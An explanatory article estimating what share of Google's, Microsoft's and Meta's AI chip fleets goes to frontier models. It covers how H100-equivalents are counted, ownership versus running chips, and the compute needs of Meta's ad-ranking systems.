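# How much of Meta's, Google's and Microsoft's AI compute goes to frontier models

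## What the big technology companies use their AI chips for

Google, Microsoft and Meta own three of the world's four largest stocks of AI chips (Amazon owns the other). Some of their chips are used to develop and run frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Google's Gemini. Others are used to choose the advertisements and posts that people see on Instagram, answer searches or draft office documents, or are rented to outside companies. None of the three companies has fully disclosed how much of its hardware goes to frontier models.

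Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how many AI chips exist, who owns them and who uses them. Its most complete estimates are for the end of 2025.

### Accelerators, training and inference

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. It does many thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions at a time. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs the tensor processing unit (TPU), Amazon designs Trainium, and Meta designs MTIA. A company's fleet is all the accelerators it owns, whatever it uses them for.

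An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, accelerators run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the right one, adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over an enormous body of text or other data. A large training run occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model it released in 2024, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

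Inference, or serving, is the use of the finished model. When someone types a question, the accelerators pass it through the model's parameters, which no longer change, to produce an answer. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but a popular product produces answers all day for hundreds of millions of people, so the total can rival the amount used for training.

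Both kinds of work are also done for ranking and recommendation models, which help determine which ads, posts or videos a person sees, and in what order. A model uses what the company knows about the person to estimate how likely they are to click on, watch or buy each candidate item, and these estimates help sort the list. This happens again whenever someone opens the app or scrolls on. Many ranking models now use the transformer, the same basic design as chatbots, and Meta trains its own ranking models on thousands of GPUs. An order for H100s is therefore little evidence of what they will be used for, because the same chip can run an advertising system or a language model.

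### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI therefore converts each fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same theoretical computing power. It chose the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to its *AI Chip Sales*.

The conversion uses each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second. An 8-bit operation handles numbers that take up only eight binary digits each, a format that gives up some precision for speed. Major labs now use such formats widely, in training as well as inference. Nvidia's specification for the H100 is 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, so for any one type of chip:

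H100e = number of chips × (that chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The total for a mixed fleet is the sum of the H100e for each chip type. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 trillion operations per second, about 0.66 of an H100, so a million of them count as roughly 660,000 H100e, less than a third of the computing power of the same number of TPUs.

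H100e doesn't account for the size and speed of a chip's memory or the software that runs it, which also affect how much useful work the chip does. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. They can be far off for inference. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A fleet's size in H100e is therefore a better guide to how much training it could do than to how many users it could serve.

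### Who owns the world's AI compute

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI computing power, or "compute", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of it had not yet been installed. By Epoch AI's count, five American hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on the largest scale, owned 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

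Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated Google's fleet at around 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and Meta's at 2.3 million, about a tenth. Using the same data, Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported just under 3.5 million for Microsoft.

| Company | H100e owned, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million |
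|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | about 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11–12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | just over 5% |

The five rows total a little over 14 million, which is consistent with the 71%. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, excluding smuggled chips. Much of the rest belonged to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

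Companies rarely publish how many chips they buy, so these totals are estimates. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's data centre revenue and divides it among the big buyers, using financial analysts' estimates and Nvidia's own statements that its largest customers bring in about half of that revenue. It then converts each buyer's share into a number of chips, adjusting slightly upward because the biggest customers pay less per chip. For 2025 it assigned about 21% of the revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta and 9% to Google.

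These estimates depend heavily on judgement, as Meta's share shows. The analysts put it at about 11% for 2024. If it had stayed there in 2025, the proportion of Meta's capital expenditure (its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers) that went to Nvidia would have fallen, even as AI drove that spending up. Epoch AI thought this implausible, so it assumed a higher share for 2025.

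Google leads the table despite its modest purchases from Nvidia, because its TPUs alone total almost 4 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimates have wide 90% intervals, from 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e for Google's fleet and from 1.87 to 2.84 million for Meta's. The totals exclude the chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves, which were far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

All of these fleets have grown since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that the amount of compute added each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, which implies that about 13 million H100e were added that year. If the 2.5-fold pace holds, additions in 2026 will be about 33 million H100e, more than all the AI compute sold in previous years.

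It is less clear how that growth divides among owners, because Epoch AI's published ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025. Google owned every TPU until then, but some now go to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which placed orders worth $21 billion to own the chips itself. In 2026 Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the TPU computing power it shipped from one fiscal quarter to the next. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to end up with 10% to 20% of 2026 production.

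### What a fleet does

Epoch AI groups a hyperscaler's uses of its AI chips into rental to cloud customers, the company's own products, and its own frontier lab. It describes their order by size as "quite unclear".

Cloud rental is a main business of Google and Microsoft. Customers pay for time on accelerators, often under multi-year contracts. Meta had no cloud division at the end of 2025. The renters include some of the leading frontier labs. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. So a chip that Google rents out may well be training another company's frontier model. Meta and Microsoft also rent compute themselves. Meta has signed contracts with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller clouds and passes it on to its own customers.

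The companies also use some of their AI chips for their own products. Meta and Google use them to rank ads and content. Google also uses them for AI features in Search, for translation and maps, and for the self-driving cars of its sister company Waymo. Microsoft uses them to run its Copilot assistants. Neither Meta nor Google says how much compute its ranking systems use, but both attribute recent growth in advertising to AI, and Meta's ads bring in more than $200 billion a year. At that scale, choosing ads even slightly better can pay for a lot of hardware. This is a good reason to doubt that a frontier lab gets all the compute it asks for, even inside a company that prioritizes frontier AI.

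The third use is the company's own frontier lab, such as Google DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs. A lab needs accelerators to run experiments, train models and serve them. Microsoft also has an internal lab, which Epoch AI considers much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Epoch AI presumes that it uses much less compute, but has no firm idea of its size.

These uses overlap. When Epoch AI describes what hyperscalers do with their chips, it lists AI Overviews, the written summaries at the top of Google's search results, as a feature of a Google product. But Gemini, a DeepMind model, generates those summaries, and Epoch AI includes the chips that produce them in its estimate of DeepMind's compute. Either choice is defensible, but it changes how a large amount of hardware is categorized.

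### Why ownership does not settle the matter

Google owns far more AI chips than OpenAI, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI appear to have used similar amounts of compute. By Epoch AI's central estimate, Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.42 million were in operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that DeepMind used 1.58 million, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million, and that OpenAI, which owned very little of its hardware, used 1.74 million. The intervals for the two estimates overlap, so DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. Using ownership to measure frontier compute would overstate DeepMind's compute about threefold and credit OpenAI with almost none.

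Even the 1.58 million is more than the compute that builds models, since it includes the chips that serve Gemini to users.

The companies' disclosures narrow the range of possible shares but don't give an exact figure. Google has disclosed the most. Its finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business, but this doesn't show how DeepMind and the company's other products share the rest. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would support its core business rather than generative AI, but that spending covers much besides accelerators. Epoch AI offers no estimate of how much compute Microsoft uses for its internal frontier work.

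Researchers must therefore estimate the share. Epoch AI starts with the chips a company owns, counts only those that are running, and multiplies by the fraction it thinks the lab uses. It bases that fraction on indirect evidence, such as reported research spending, announcements of large clusters and analysts' remarks. For Meta, it estimated a fraction between 33% and 80%, and called its method "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

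## Decide what to count

The share of a company's AI compute that goes to frontier models depends on which activities count as frontier work, which chips make up the total, and what unit they are measured in. People often leave these choices unstated. Two analysts can agree on every fact about a company's chips and still report shares of 2.5% and 50%, so it helps to settle the choices before calculating.

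### Three definitions of frontier use

The narrowest definition counts only final training runs, which produce the models a lab releases. A final run includes pre-training on a huge body of data and post-training, which turns the result into a useful assistant. When people discuss the cost of training a particular model, they usually mean the cost of its final run.

A lab does much more computing before the final run. It tests ideas on small models, repeats the promising ones at larger scales, generates synthetic data and trains some models it never releases. A wider definition includes all of this work along with the final runs. A company's development share is the fraction of its running chips that do this work.

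The widest definition, the lab share, also counts serving. It is the fraction of running chips that the lab uses for any purpose, including answering its models' users. Epoch AI's figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs follow this definition, and they also include basic AI research that may have little to do with frontier models.

Suppose a company has 1,000 accelerators running, all of the same type, and uses them like this (the numbers are invented):

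| Use | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Rented to cloud customers | 300 |
| Ranking and other products | 200 |
| Serving the lab's models | 250 |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models | 225 |
| Final training runs | 25 |

Final training runs take 2.5% of this fleet. The development share is 25%, and the lab share is 50%, twenty times the narrowest figure.

The proportions inside the invented lab resemble OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* put final runs at 9.6% of the company's development compute in 2024. It also found 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. With MiniMax's proportion, the invented company's final runs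 would occupy about 57 chips instead of 25. None of these developers is part of a hyperscaler, so the figures are only a rough guide to Google or Meta.

The 25 chips are also an average over the year. Final runs are large and short, so the same work could occupy 100 chips for three months and none for the rest of the year. Final training would then take up 10% of the fleet on any day in those three months. An estimate based on the narrowest definition therefore needs to include the period it covers as well as a date.

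The right definition depends on the question. The final run is the one to use for estimating what it would cost to repeat a known training recipe. The development share is a better measure of how much a company invests in building more capable models. The lab share is better for comparing DeepMind with OpenAI, because OpenAI's published capacity includes the chips that serve ChatGPT.

Even the widest definition leaves some cases unclear. Epoch AI says it has no definition of a "frontier AI" use, and gives image and video generators as an unresolved case. It counts all of Meta Superintelligence Labs, although a core team called TBD does the work on frontier language models. Counting whole labs makes an estimate easier to compare with what companies say about them, but it includes some work that isn't at the frontier.

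### Rules for doubtful cases

For the Gemini summaries in Google's search results, the simplest rule is to go by who built the model, which puts the chips in the lab share but not in the development share. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind similarly includes Gemini products in which DeepMind may have no direct involvement. But DeepMind can't necessarily take those chips from Search to train its next model, so the lab share may overstate how much hardware DeepMind controls. Google also reports most business use of Gemini under Google Cloud, so anyone who treats all of Cloud as rented to outsiders will leave that use out of the lab share.

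Advertising models can share both chips and basic design with chatbots, so they have to be classified by purpose. A model that only predicts how people will respond to ads isn't general-purpose, and its chips should stay out of both shares however large the training run. This rule is harder to apply inside a lab, where the same research may improve both kinds of model. Epoch AI, for example, isn't sure how much of DeepMind's work supports Google's core business. The rule would also understate how much compute a company could put into language models, because it could move many of the GPUs that train its ads models to that work.

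Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud and sells access to customers. The chips it uses for this serve frontier models, but Microsoft's lab didn't build the models and OpenAI doesn't control the chips, so they fit best on a separate line, outside Microsoft's lab share. In September 2026, Epoch AI's high estimate for this compute was roughly 25% of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, so that is up to about 435,000 H100e, or an eighth of all the compute Microsoft owned. A few months earlier, Epoch AI had allowed for as much as 50%.

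The case for crediting these chips to OpenAI has weakened. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from them, but it has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026. When clouds sell Anthropic's models, by contrast, Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes those chips in Anthropic's total. Assigning chips by payments and revenue is consistent, but two chips doing identical work can fall into different categories because of a contract. A count of all the Microsoft hardware that runs frontier models, whoever developed them, has to add the separate line back in.

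Google also rents chips to Anthropic, a direct rival of DeepMind. These chips should remain part of Google's fleet, since Google owns them, but their work counts towards Anthropic's compute, not DeepMind's. Epoch AI follows this rule, which prevents an analyst from counting the same chip for both labs. However, if a company's own lab uses only a small share of its chips, the rule can make the company look like a minor supplier of frontier AI when it is a major one. An estimate of Google's contribution to the whole industry should therefore include the Google chips that train Claude.

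### Owned, running and rented chips

The choice of denominator can move the result almost as much. Suppose that the invented company owns 1,350 accelerators, of which the 1,000 in the earlier table are running, and that its lab rents another 100 from a smaller cloud:

| What counts as the whole | Lab's chips ÷ whole | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All chips owned | 500 ÷ 1,350 | 37% |
| Owned chips that are running | 500 ÷ 1,000 | 50% |
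| Running chips plus those rented in | 600 ÷ 1,100 | 55% |
| Running chips minus those rented out | 500 ÷ 700 | 71% |

The second row is the lab share as defined above. It excludes chips still in boxes, which aren't in use, but counts chips rented to customers, because renting them out is one way the company has chosen to use its hardware. Without the rented chips, it would measure only how the company divides the chips it keeps for its own use.

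An analyst can easily add the extra 100 rented-in chips to the lab's total but not to the whole. The result is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%, which doesn't describe any real fleet. It is safer to add the rented-in chips to both numbers or report them separately.

At the end of 2025 this would have made little difference for Meta. Epoch AI estimated that Meta was spending about $1.06 billion a year on rented compute, at $1.34 for each hour of one H100e. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

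$1.06 billion ÷ ($1.34 × 8,760) ≈ 90,000 H100e

That is about 5% of the computing power Meta had running in its own fleet. The estimate ranges from zero to 279,000 H100e because most of Meta's rental contracts had only just begun. At full scale, the publicly reported contracts would cost $7–8 billion a year, if an unconfirmed deal with Oracle runs for six years. At the same price, they would supply 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, more than a third of what Meta had running at the end of 2025. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, probably about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

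Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without a strict legal test of ownership. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site. This informal approach is reasonable for estimating who controls the hardware, but Epoch AI warns against using its figures to value a company's assets.

### From chips owned to chips running

Epoch AI's revenue-based totals include chips that aren't yet in use. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware to its immediate customer, which is often a firm that assembles servers. The chips may then spend weeks or months in assembly, transport, storage and installation.

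There is little evidence about this delay. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut the time to weeks. In early 2025, overheating in Nvidia's new GB200 racks held up many installations for months, even after the cloud companies had received the racks. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a middle value of about one quarter.

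A delay matters more when a fleet is growing fast, because recent purchases then make up more of the total. If a fleet grows at a steady rate and every chip takes equally long to install, the running fraction is:

running fraction = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)

| Yearly growth | Half a quarter's delay | One quarter | Two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 98% | 96% | 91% |
| 3-fold | 87% | 76% | 58% |

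The delay between selling chips and putting them into operation matters a lot for 2025 because the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year. It would matter little if the stock were growing slowly. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of the year, Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million were in operation if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two.

For the two companies, Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 are:

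| Company | H100e owned | Running fraction | H100e running | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 0.69 | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 0.74 | 1.72 million | 1.31–2.29 million |

Multiplying the rounded numbers gives 3.44 million and 1.71 million. These differ slightly from Epoch AI's published figures because Epoch AI repeated the calculation many times, drawing each input from its range, and published the median result.

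Epoch AI assumed the same range of delays for both companies, but Google's running fraction is lower because its fleet grew faster, about 3.7-fold during 2025 compared with 2.8-fold for Meta. With a delay of one quarter, the formula gives 72% for Google and 77% for Meta. Epoch AI's fractions are slightly lower, as would be expected if purchases were heaviest towards the end of the year.

Google owned about 1.56 million H100e that weren't yet working, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for all of DeepMind. DeepMind's compute was 46% of what Google was running but only 32% of what Google owned, so mistaking the second figure for the first would make the company seem far less committed to its lab.

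Nobody outside Google knows whether a quarter is the right delay. For CoreWeave at the end of 2025, Epoch AI assumed only about five weeks, partly because a company adding chips on that scale would lose a lot of money by leaving them in storage. The same is true of any large buyer, so Google's delay may well have been shorter than a quarter by then. If it was also about five weeks, the formula would give Google about 4.4 million H100e in operation, close to the top of Epoch AI's interval. But a lack of power or finished buildings can still hold up a company that wants to move quickly.

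Using one delay for every chip is a simplification. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of a company that stores two-thirds of its chips for a year and installs the rest immediately. If that company's purchases had tripled its fleet during the year, assuming a uniform one-year delay would give a figure of only 33% of the fleet in operation. The true figure would be 56%, since a third of the chips bought that year would already be working.

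The delay has mattered more in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. That is 40% of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025, although some of the TPUs may have gone to Anthropic. A count of chips sold by the end of that quarter would include most of these TPUs, even if few were in use yet.

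Some counts already exclude chips that aren't running. For xAI, which SpaceX now owns, Epoch AI starts from the capacity of working data centres. Adjusting such a figure for the delay before chips start running would remove the same chips twice, so it is important to check what a published total includes before adjusting it.

### Chips, operations, power or dollars

In the invented fleet all the accelerators were alike, so it made no difference how anyone measured them. Real fleets mix generations. Suppose now that the lab has 500 B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and that the other 500 chips are H100s. Using Epoch AI's estimates for each chip, the lab's share of the fleet would be:

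| Measure | One H100 | One B200 | Lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Power, including servers and networking | 1,472 watts | 2,080 watts | 59% |
| Purchase price | about $25,000 | about $37,000 | 60% |
| Peak 8-bit operations | 1 H100e | 2.53 H100e | 72% |

The measures differ because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt and per dollar. If a company gives its newest chips to its lab, the lab's share will look smallest in a simple count and largest in H100e. If the newest chips go to cloud customers instead, the order reverses.

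Google has said that about half of its "ML compute" goes to Cloud, without saying whether that means half of the power, dollars, computing power or something else. Epoch AI assumes it means computing power and allows a range of 45% to 55%. That range may be too narrow if Cloud and the rest of Google use different mixes of chips.

Companies often give their capacity in gigawatts, which can also be counted in several ways. The chip maker's rating covers the chip alone. "IT power" adds the rest of the server and the network, and facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. A whole data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so comparing one company's chip power with another's facility power can produce a twofold error.

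Dollar figures also depend on who owns the chips. A lab that rents chips pays for the cloud company's profit, while DeepMind uses chips that its parent designs. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm that Epoch AI cites, estimated that Google's seventh-generation TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. A dollar Google spends on its own chips therefore buys much more computing than a dollar OpenAI spends on rented ones. Capital expenditure is an even less precise measure because it covers much besides accelerators.

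Epoch AI bases the H100e on peak operations, which describe what a chip could do if it were fully busy. When Epoch AI says a lab "used" an amount of compute, it means the chips were available to the lab. Some may have been idle, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many.

Even a busy chip works far below its peak speed. In its study of final training runs, Epoch AI assumed that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of that peak. Experiments tend to do worse, because jobs fail and researchers spend time debugging or preparing the next run. If the invented lab's final runs reached 30% and its other development work reached 15%, the final runs would perform 18% of the development arithmetic on 10% of the development chips.

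The same difference may exist between ranking models and language models. Meta (2026) wrote in August that training its recommendation models requires hundreds of accelerators to exchange data frequently. On GPUs, these exchanges compete with the arithmetic for the same resources, which often leaves the hardware underused. If language models keep their GPUs busier, the lab's share of the arithmetic will be higher than its share of the chips. Meta doesn't publish the figures needed to check this.

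### What the counts leave out

Epoch AI's totals exclude Meta's own MTIA chips, which is the most important gap in the data for Meta. In March, Meta (2026) said it had deployed hundreds of thousands of these chips to run the models that choose content and ads.

Leaving these chips out makes Meta's lab share look too high, because they add to the fleet but do little or no work for the lab. The error was probably small at the end of 2025. If Meta had 300,000 MTIA chips, each with a fifth of the computing power of an H100 (both numbers are illustrative), they would add 60,000 H100e to the 1.72 million it had running. A lab share of 50% would fall to about 48%.

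The correction will become larger and harder to make. Meta has already put the MTIA 300, which trains ranking models, into production, and it plans three more versions for 2026 and 2027. It intends the new versions for generative AI as well as ranking, so an analyst won't be able to assume that every MTIA chip is used to rank ads and posts. Broadcom told investors in June that it expected to deploy 3 gigawatts of MTIA chips for Meta by the end of 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). For comparison, OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts. Deliveries of the first gigawatt for Meta are due to start in the second half of 2027.

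## What Meta's ranking systems need accelerators for

Meta's MTIA chips handle only part of its ranking work, and the rest runs on GPUs that the company's frontier lab could otherwise use. Meta has published a lot about its ranking systems, especially for ads, which gives some idea of how much hardware they need.

### How an ad or a post reaches the screen

An advertiser gives Meta an ad and a goal, such as getting people to visit a website or buy something. Matt Steiner, the Meta vice-president in charge of advertising infrastructure, told Sekar and Lyons in *Meta VP Matt Steiner on Ads Infra, GPUs, MTIA, and LLM-Written Kernels* that Meta keeps a list of the ads each person could see. When someone opens Instagram or Facebook, he said, Meta's servers have about a second to return the best ones. More than 3 billion people use Meta's apps every day.

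The servers choose ads in two steps. The first, retrieval, cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand, according to Meta (2024). In the second, ranking, larger models estimate how likely the person is to do what each advertiser wants. The servers multiply that probability by the action's value to the advertiser and sort the ads by the resulting score.

Retrieval handles about a thousand times as many ads as the later steps, so to use the same total computing power, it can use only about a thousandth as much on each ad. That is why Meta doesn't run its best model on every ad.

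*The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook choosing posts in much the same way. Light models filtered thousands of possible posts, and heavier models ranked those that remained to choose the few dozen to show. Each request had a deadline of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The servers stopped any job that missed it, even though this made the recommendations worse.

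### Andromeda and Lattice

Andromeda, which Meta announced in December 2024, is its retrieval system for ads. Earlier retrieval systems relied on many hand-written rules and could personalize results only slightly. Andromeda uses a neural network that runs on MTIA chips and on Nvidia's Grace Hopper, a processor and GPU joined by a fast connection. It sorts ads into a tree of groups and searches only the most promising branches, so the work grows more slowly than the number of ads. Meta said the design allowed a 10,000-fold increase in "model capacity". This can't mean 10,000 times as much hardware, since the purpose of the tree is to avoid most of the computing.

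Andromeda also uses more complex models for the most valuable ads, and adjusts their complexity to the hardware available at that moment. It therefore has no fixed hardware requirement, and can run on fewer chips when they are scarce or use extra chips to select ads better.

Software can also change how many accelerators Meta needs. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) described an AI agent that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run models on particular chips. The agent's kernels let Nvidia GPUs process over 60% more Andromeda requests in the same time. Meta could serve the same traffic with less than two-thirds of the GPUs, or keep them all and run a larger model.

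Lattice merges ranking models. An ad can appear in a feed, a story or a short video, and its goal might be a click or a purchase. Meta used to train and run hundreds of separate models for these cases (Meta, 2023). *Meta Lattice* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that modern recommenders cover thousands of combinations of setting and goal, each of which traditionally needed its own model.

Lattice groups combinations that involve many of the same people and ads, and trains one model for each group. It separates clicks, which happen within seconds, from purchases, which may take days. A merged model needs only one copy of what Meta knows about a person's interests and does the shared calculations once. Luo and colleagues reported that Lattice saved 20% of computing capacity across a representative set of Meta's ad models while increasing conversions (the purchases or other actions that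 advertisers want) by 6%.

### GEM and the Adaptive Ranking Model

GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, is the largest model Meta trains for choosing ads. It is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data as a basis for many others. Meta trains it on ads and on records of what people viewed, clicked and bought. GEM is too large to run each time someone opens an app, so Meta uses distillation, in which smaller models learn both to reproduce GEM's predictions and to predict what people actually did.

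In November 2025, Meta said that GEM passes what it has learned to hundreds of models that choose ads for users. Some learn directly from GEM, and others from specialized models that GEM has trained. Producing the predictions they learn from takes GPU time in addition to GEM's own training. Unlike a language model, GEM trains continuously, because people's interests and the available ads keep changing. So its GPUs don't all become free for other work after a few months, as a language model's might after its final training run.

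The same account said that a new training system had increased the useful arithmetic 23-fold by using 16 times as many GPUs, each about 1.43 times as efficiently (16 × 1.43 ≈ 23). By August 2026, according to Meta, GEM was training on "several thousand of the latest-generation GPUs", and the arithmetic had grown another fourfold in 12 months. GEM reached 20–25% of the GPUs' peak speed, twice the earlier figure. At twice the efficiency, four times the arithmetic needs only about twice the peak GPU capacity, so GEM's hardware grew less than its training arithmetic.

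Distillation loses some of what a large model has learned, so Meta built the Adaptive Ranking Model, a less compressed relative of GEM that is still small enough to serve. It has about a trillion parameters, returns results in roughly a tenth of a second and has helped choose ads on Instagram since the last quarter of 2025. Meta said it uses around 10 billion operations per token (one item of input, such as a past click), similar to a leading language model. The model saves computation by processing a person's history once and reusing the result for every candidate ad, and it uses more computation for people with long histories. Meta reported 3% more conversions among targeted users.

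Another way to meet the deadline is to do most of the work before anyone opens the app. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described a large model that processes people's histories in the background and saves a summary that a smaller model uses when choosing ads. This design raised conversions by 4.3% on Facebook's feed and short videos. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (August 2026) described the same division between offline and live models. With this design, the one-second limit no longer caps how much computing Meta can usefully do for each person.

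### Why ranking strains memory and networks

Most of a ranking model's parameters are in embedding tables. A table might have a row of numbers for each ad or each user. To process an example, the chip fetches the few rows it needs and adds them together, so it needs fast access to a huge table but does little arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues counted 0.25 operations per byte read from memory for these lookups, compared with 18 for a fully connected layer, which does the kind of dense arithmetic that also dominates language models.

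For this reason a trillion parameters mean something different in the two kinds of model. GEM has trillions of parameters in its tables and only billions elsewhere. In 2023, two of Meta's infrastructure specialists, Lapukhov and Björlin, in *Leading with open Models, frameworks, and systems*, described recommenders as ten times the size of language models, with a thousandth of the arithmetic. Their comparison of training jobs shows how differently the two used hardware at the time:

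| | Ranking | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per job | tens to hundreds | 8,000–16,000 |
| Main limit | moving data | arithmetic |

The largest tables don't fit in one GPU's memory, so Meta splits them among many GPUs, which must constantly exchange rows. The training examples are also bulky. Steiner pointed out that nearly everyone would complete "to be or not to" with the same word, but the best next ad depends on who is looking. Each example therefore has to include information about a person's interests, and the chip needs more memory and a faster network for the same amount of arithmetic.

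Steiner contrasted this with language models, which he called "embarrassingly parallel", or easily split into independent pieces. He overstated how independent the pieces are. Lapukhov and Björlin expected language-model training to split a single model across 64 to 128 GPUs, with connections of about a terabyte per second.

People's histories also vary in length, from hundreds of tokens to tens of thousands. Padding them all to the same length could waste up to half of the computing. Without padding, the GPUs with longer histories take longer and the others wait. Meta wrote new kernels for GEM because existing ones were designed for the long, regular inputs of language models.

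Small rounding errors can noticeably worsen predictions of whether someone will click, so Meta uses 8-bit arithmetic in only some parts of GEM and the Adaptive Ranking Model. The newest GPUs run 16-bit operations at half the speed of 8-bit ones. Since the H100e measures peak 8-bit speed, it overstates the computing speed these models can use.

It also undervalues chips designed for ranking. Meta's *Introducing Our Next Generation Infrastructure for AI* explained in April 2024 that MTIA balances arithmetic with the speed and size of its memory. The first version performed about 102 trillion 8-bit operations per second, around 5% of an H100's rate, but used only 25 watts.

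Meta has narrowed the gap in accelerator utilization between its biggest ranking models and language models. GEM reaches 20–25% of peak speed, which is within the 15–35% that Epoch AI assumed for pre-training language models, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of peak speed. The Adaptive Ranking Model reaches 35% while serving.

### One model compared with the fleet

GEM's size might seem to explain why ranking needs so much of Meta's hardware. But suppose that "several thousand" means 5,000 and that the GPUs are GB200s, which Epoch AI counts as 2.53 H100e each. Meta had about 1.72 million H100e running at the end of 2025, so GEM's share would be:

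5,000 × 2.53 ÷ 1.72 million ≈ 0.7%

With 10,000 GPUs, the share would be 1.5%. Meta gave its figure in August 2026, when its fleet was larger, so the true share was probably smaller. Filling half of the end-2025 fleet would take 68 training jobs of this size running at once, so training one ads model can't account for anything close to half.

Serving is a better candidate. Meta launched the Adaptive Ranking Model on Instagram, but suppose it handled every ad request on all of Meta's apps. Assume that 3 billion people each generate 50 requests a day, and that each request involves 1,000 tokens of history (the 50 and the 1,000 are illustrative):

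- 3 billion × 50 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 million requests per second
- 1.7 million × 1,000 tokens × 10 billion operations ≈ 17 quintillion operations per second
- 17 quintillion ÷ (1,979 trillion × 35%) ≈ 25,000 H100e

That is about twice the estimate for GEM's training. At 10,000 tokens per request, serving would need 250,000 H100e, or 15% of the running fleet. Meta would also need spare capacity for the busiest hours. These figures cover one ranking model for ads and exclude retrieval and the models that choose posts and videos. However, some serving runs on MTIA chips, which Epoch AI's total leaves out, so that share doesn't account for any of the 1.72 million H100e.

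The other ranking models also need training. Each may be far smaller than GEM, but there are hundreds of them for ads alone. In 2023, Meta had clusters of about 4,000 GPUs, and each cluster ran hundreds of ranking jobs at a time. A fleet can therefore use a lot of compute for ranking without running any single job large enough to attract attention.

Meta also needs accelerators for experiments. Steiner said that Meta finds improvements by training many models with different designs and settings. Over half of its experiments used smaller versions of GEM, which implies that many others used something closer to full size. A successful experiment can also make more hardware worth buying. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Compute* reported a belief that Meta could make its ad recommenders more than ten times as complex, which would take more chips for both training and serving.

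No published figure covers all of these uses. Epoch AI found only informal estimates, including a podcast remark in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Meta's technical publications make a share of that size believable but don't provide enough information to calculate it.

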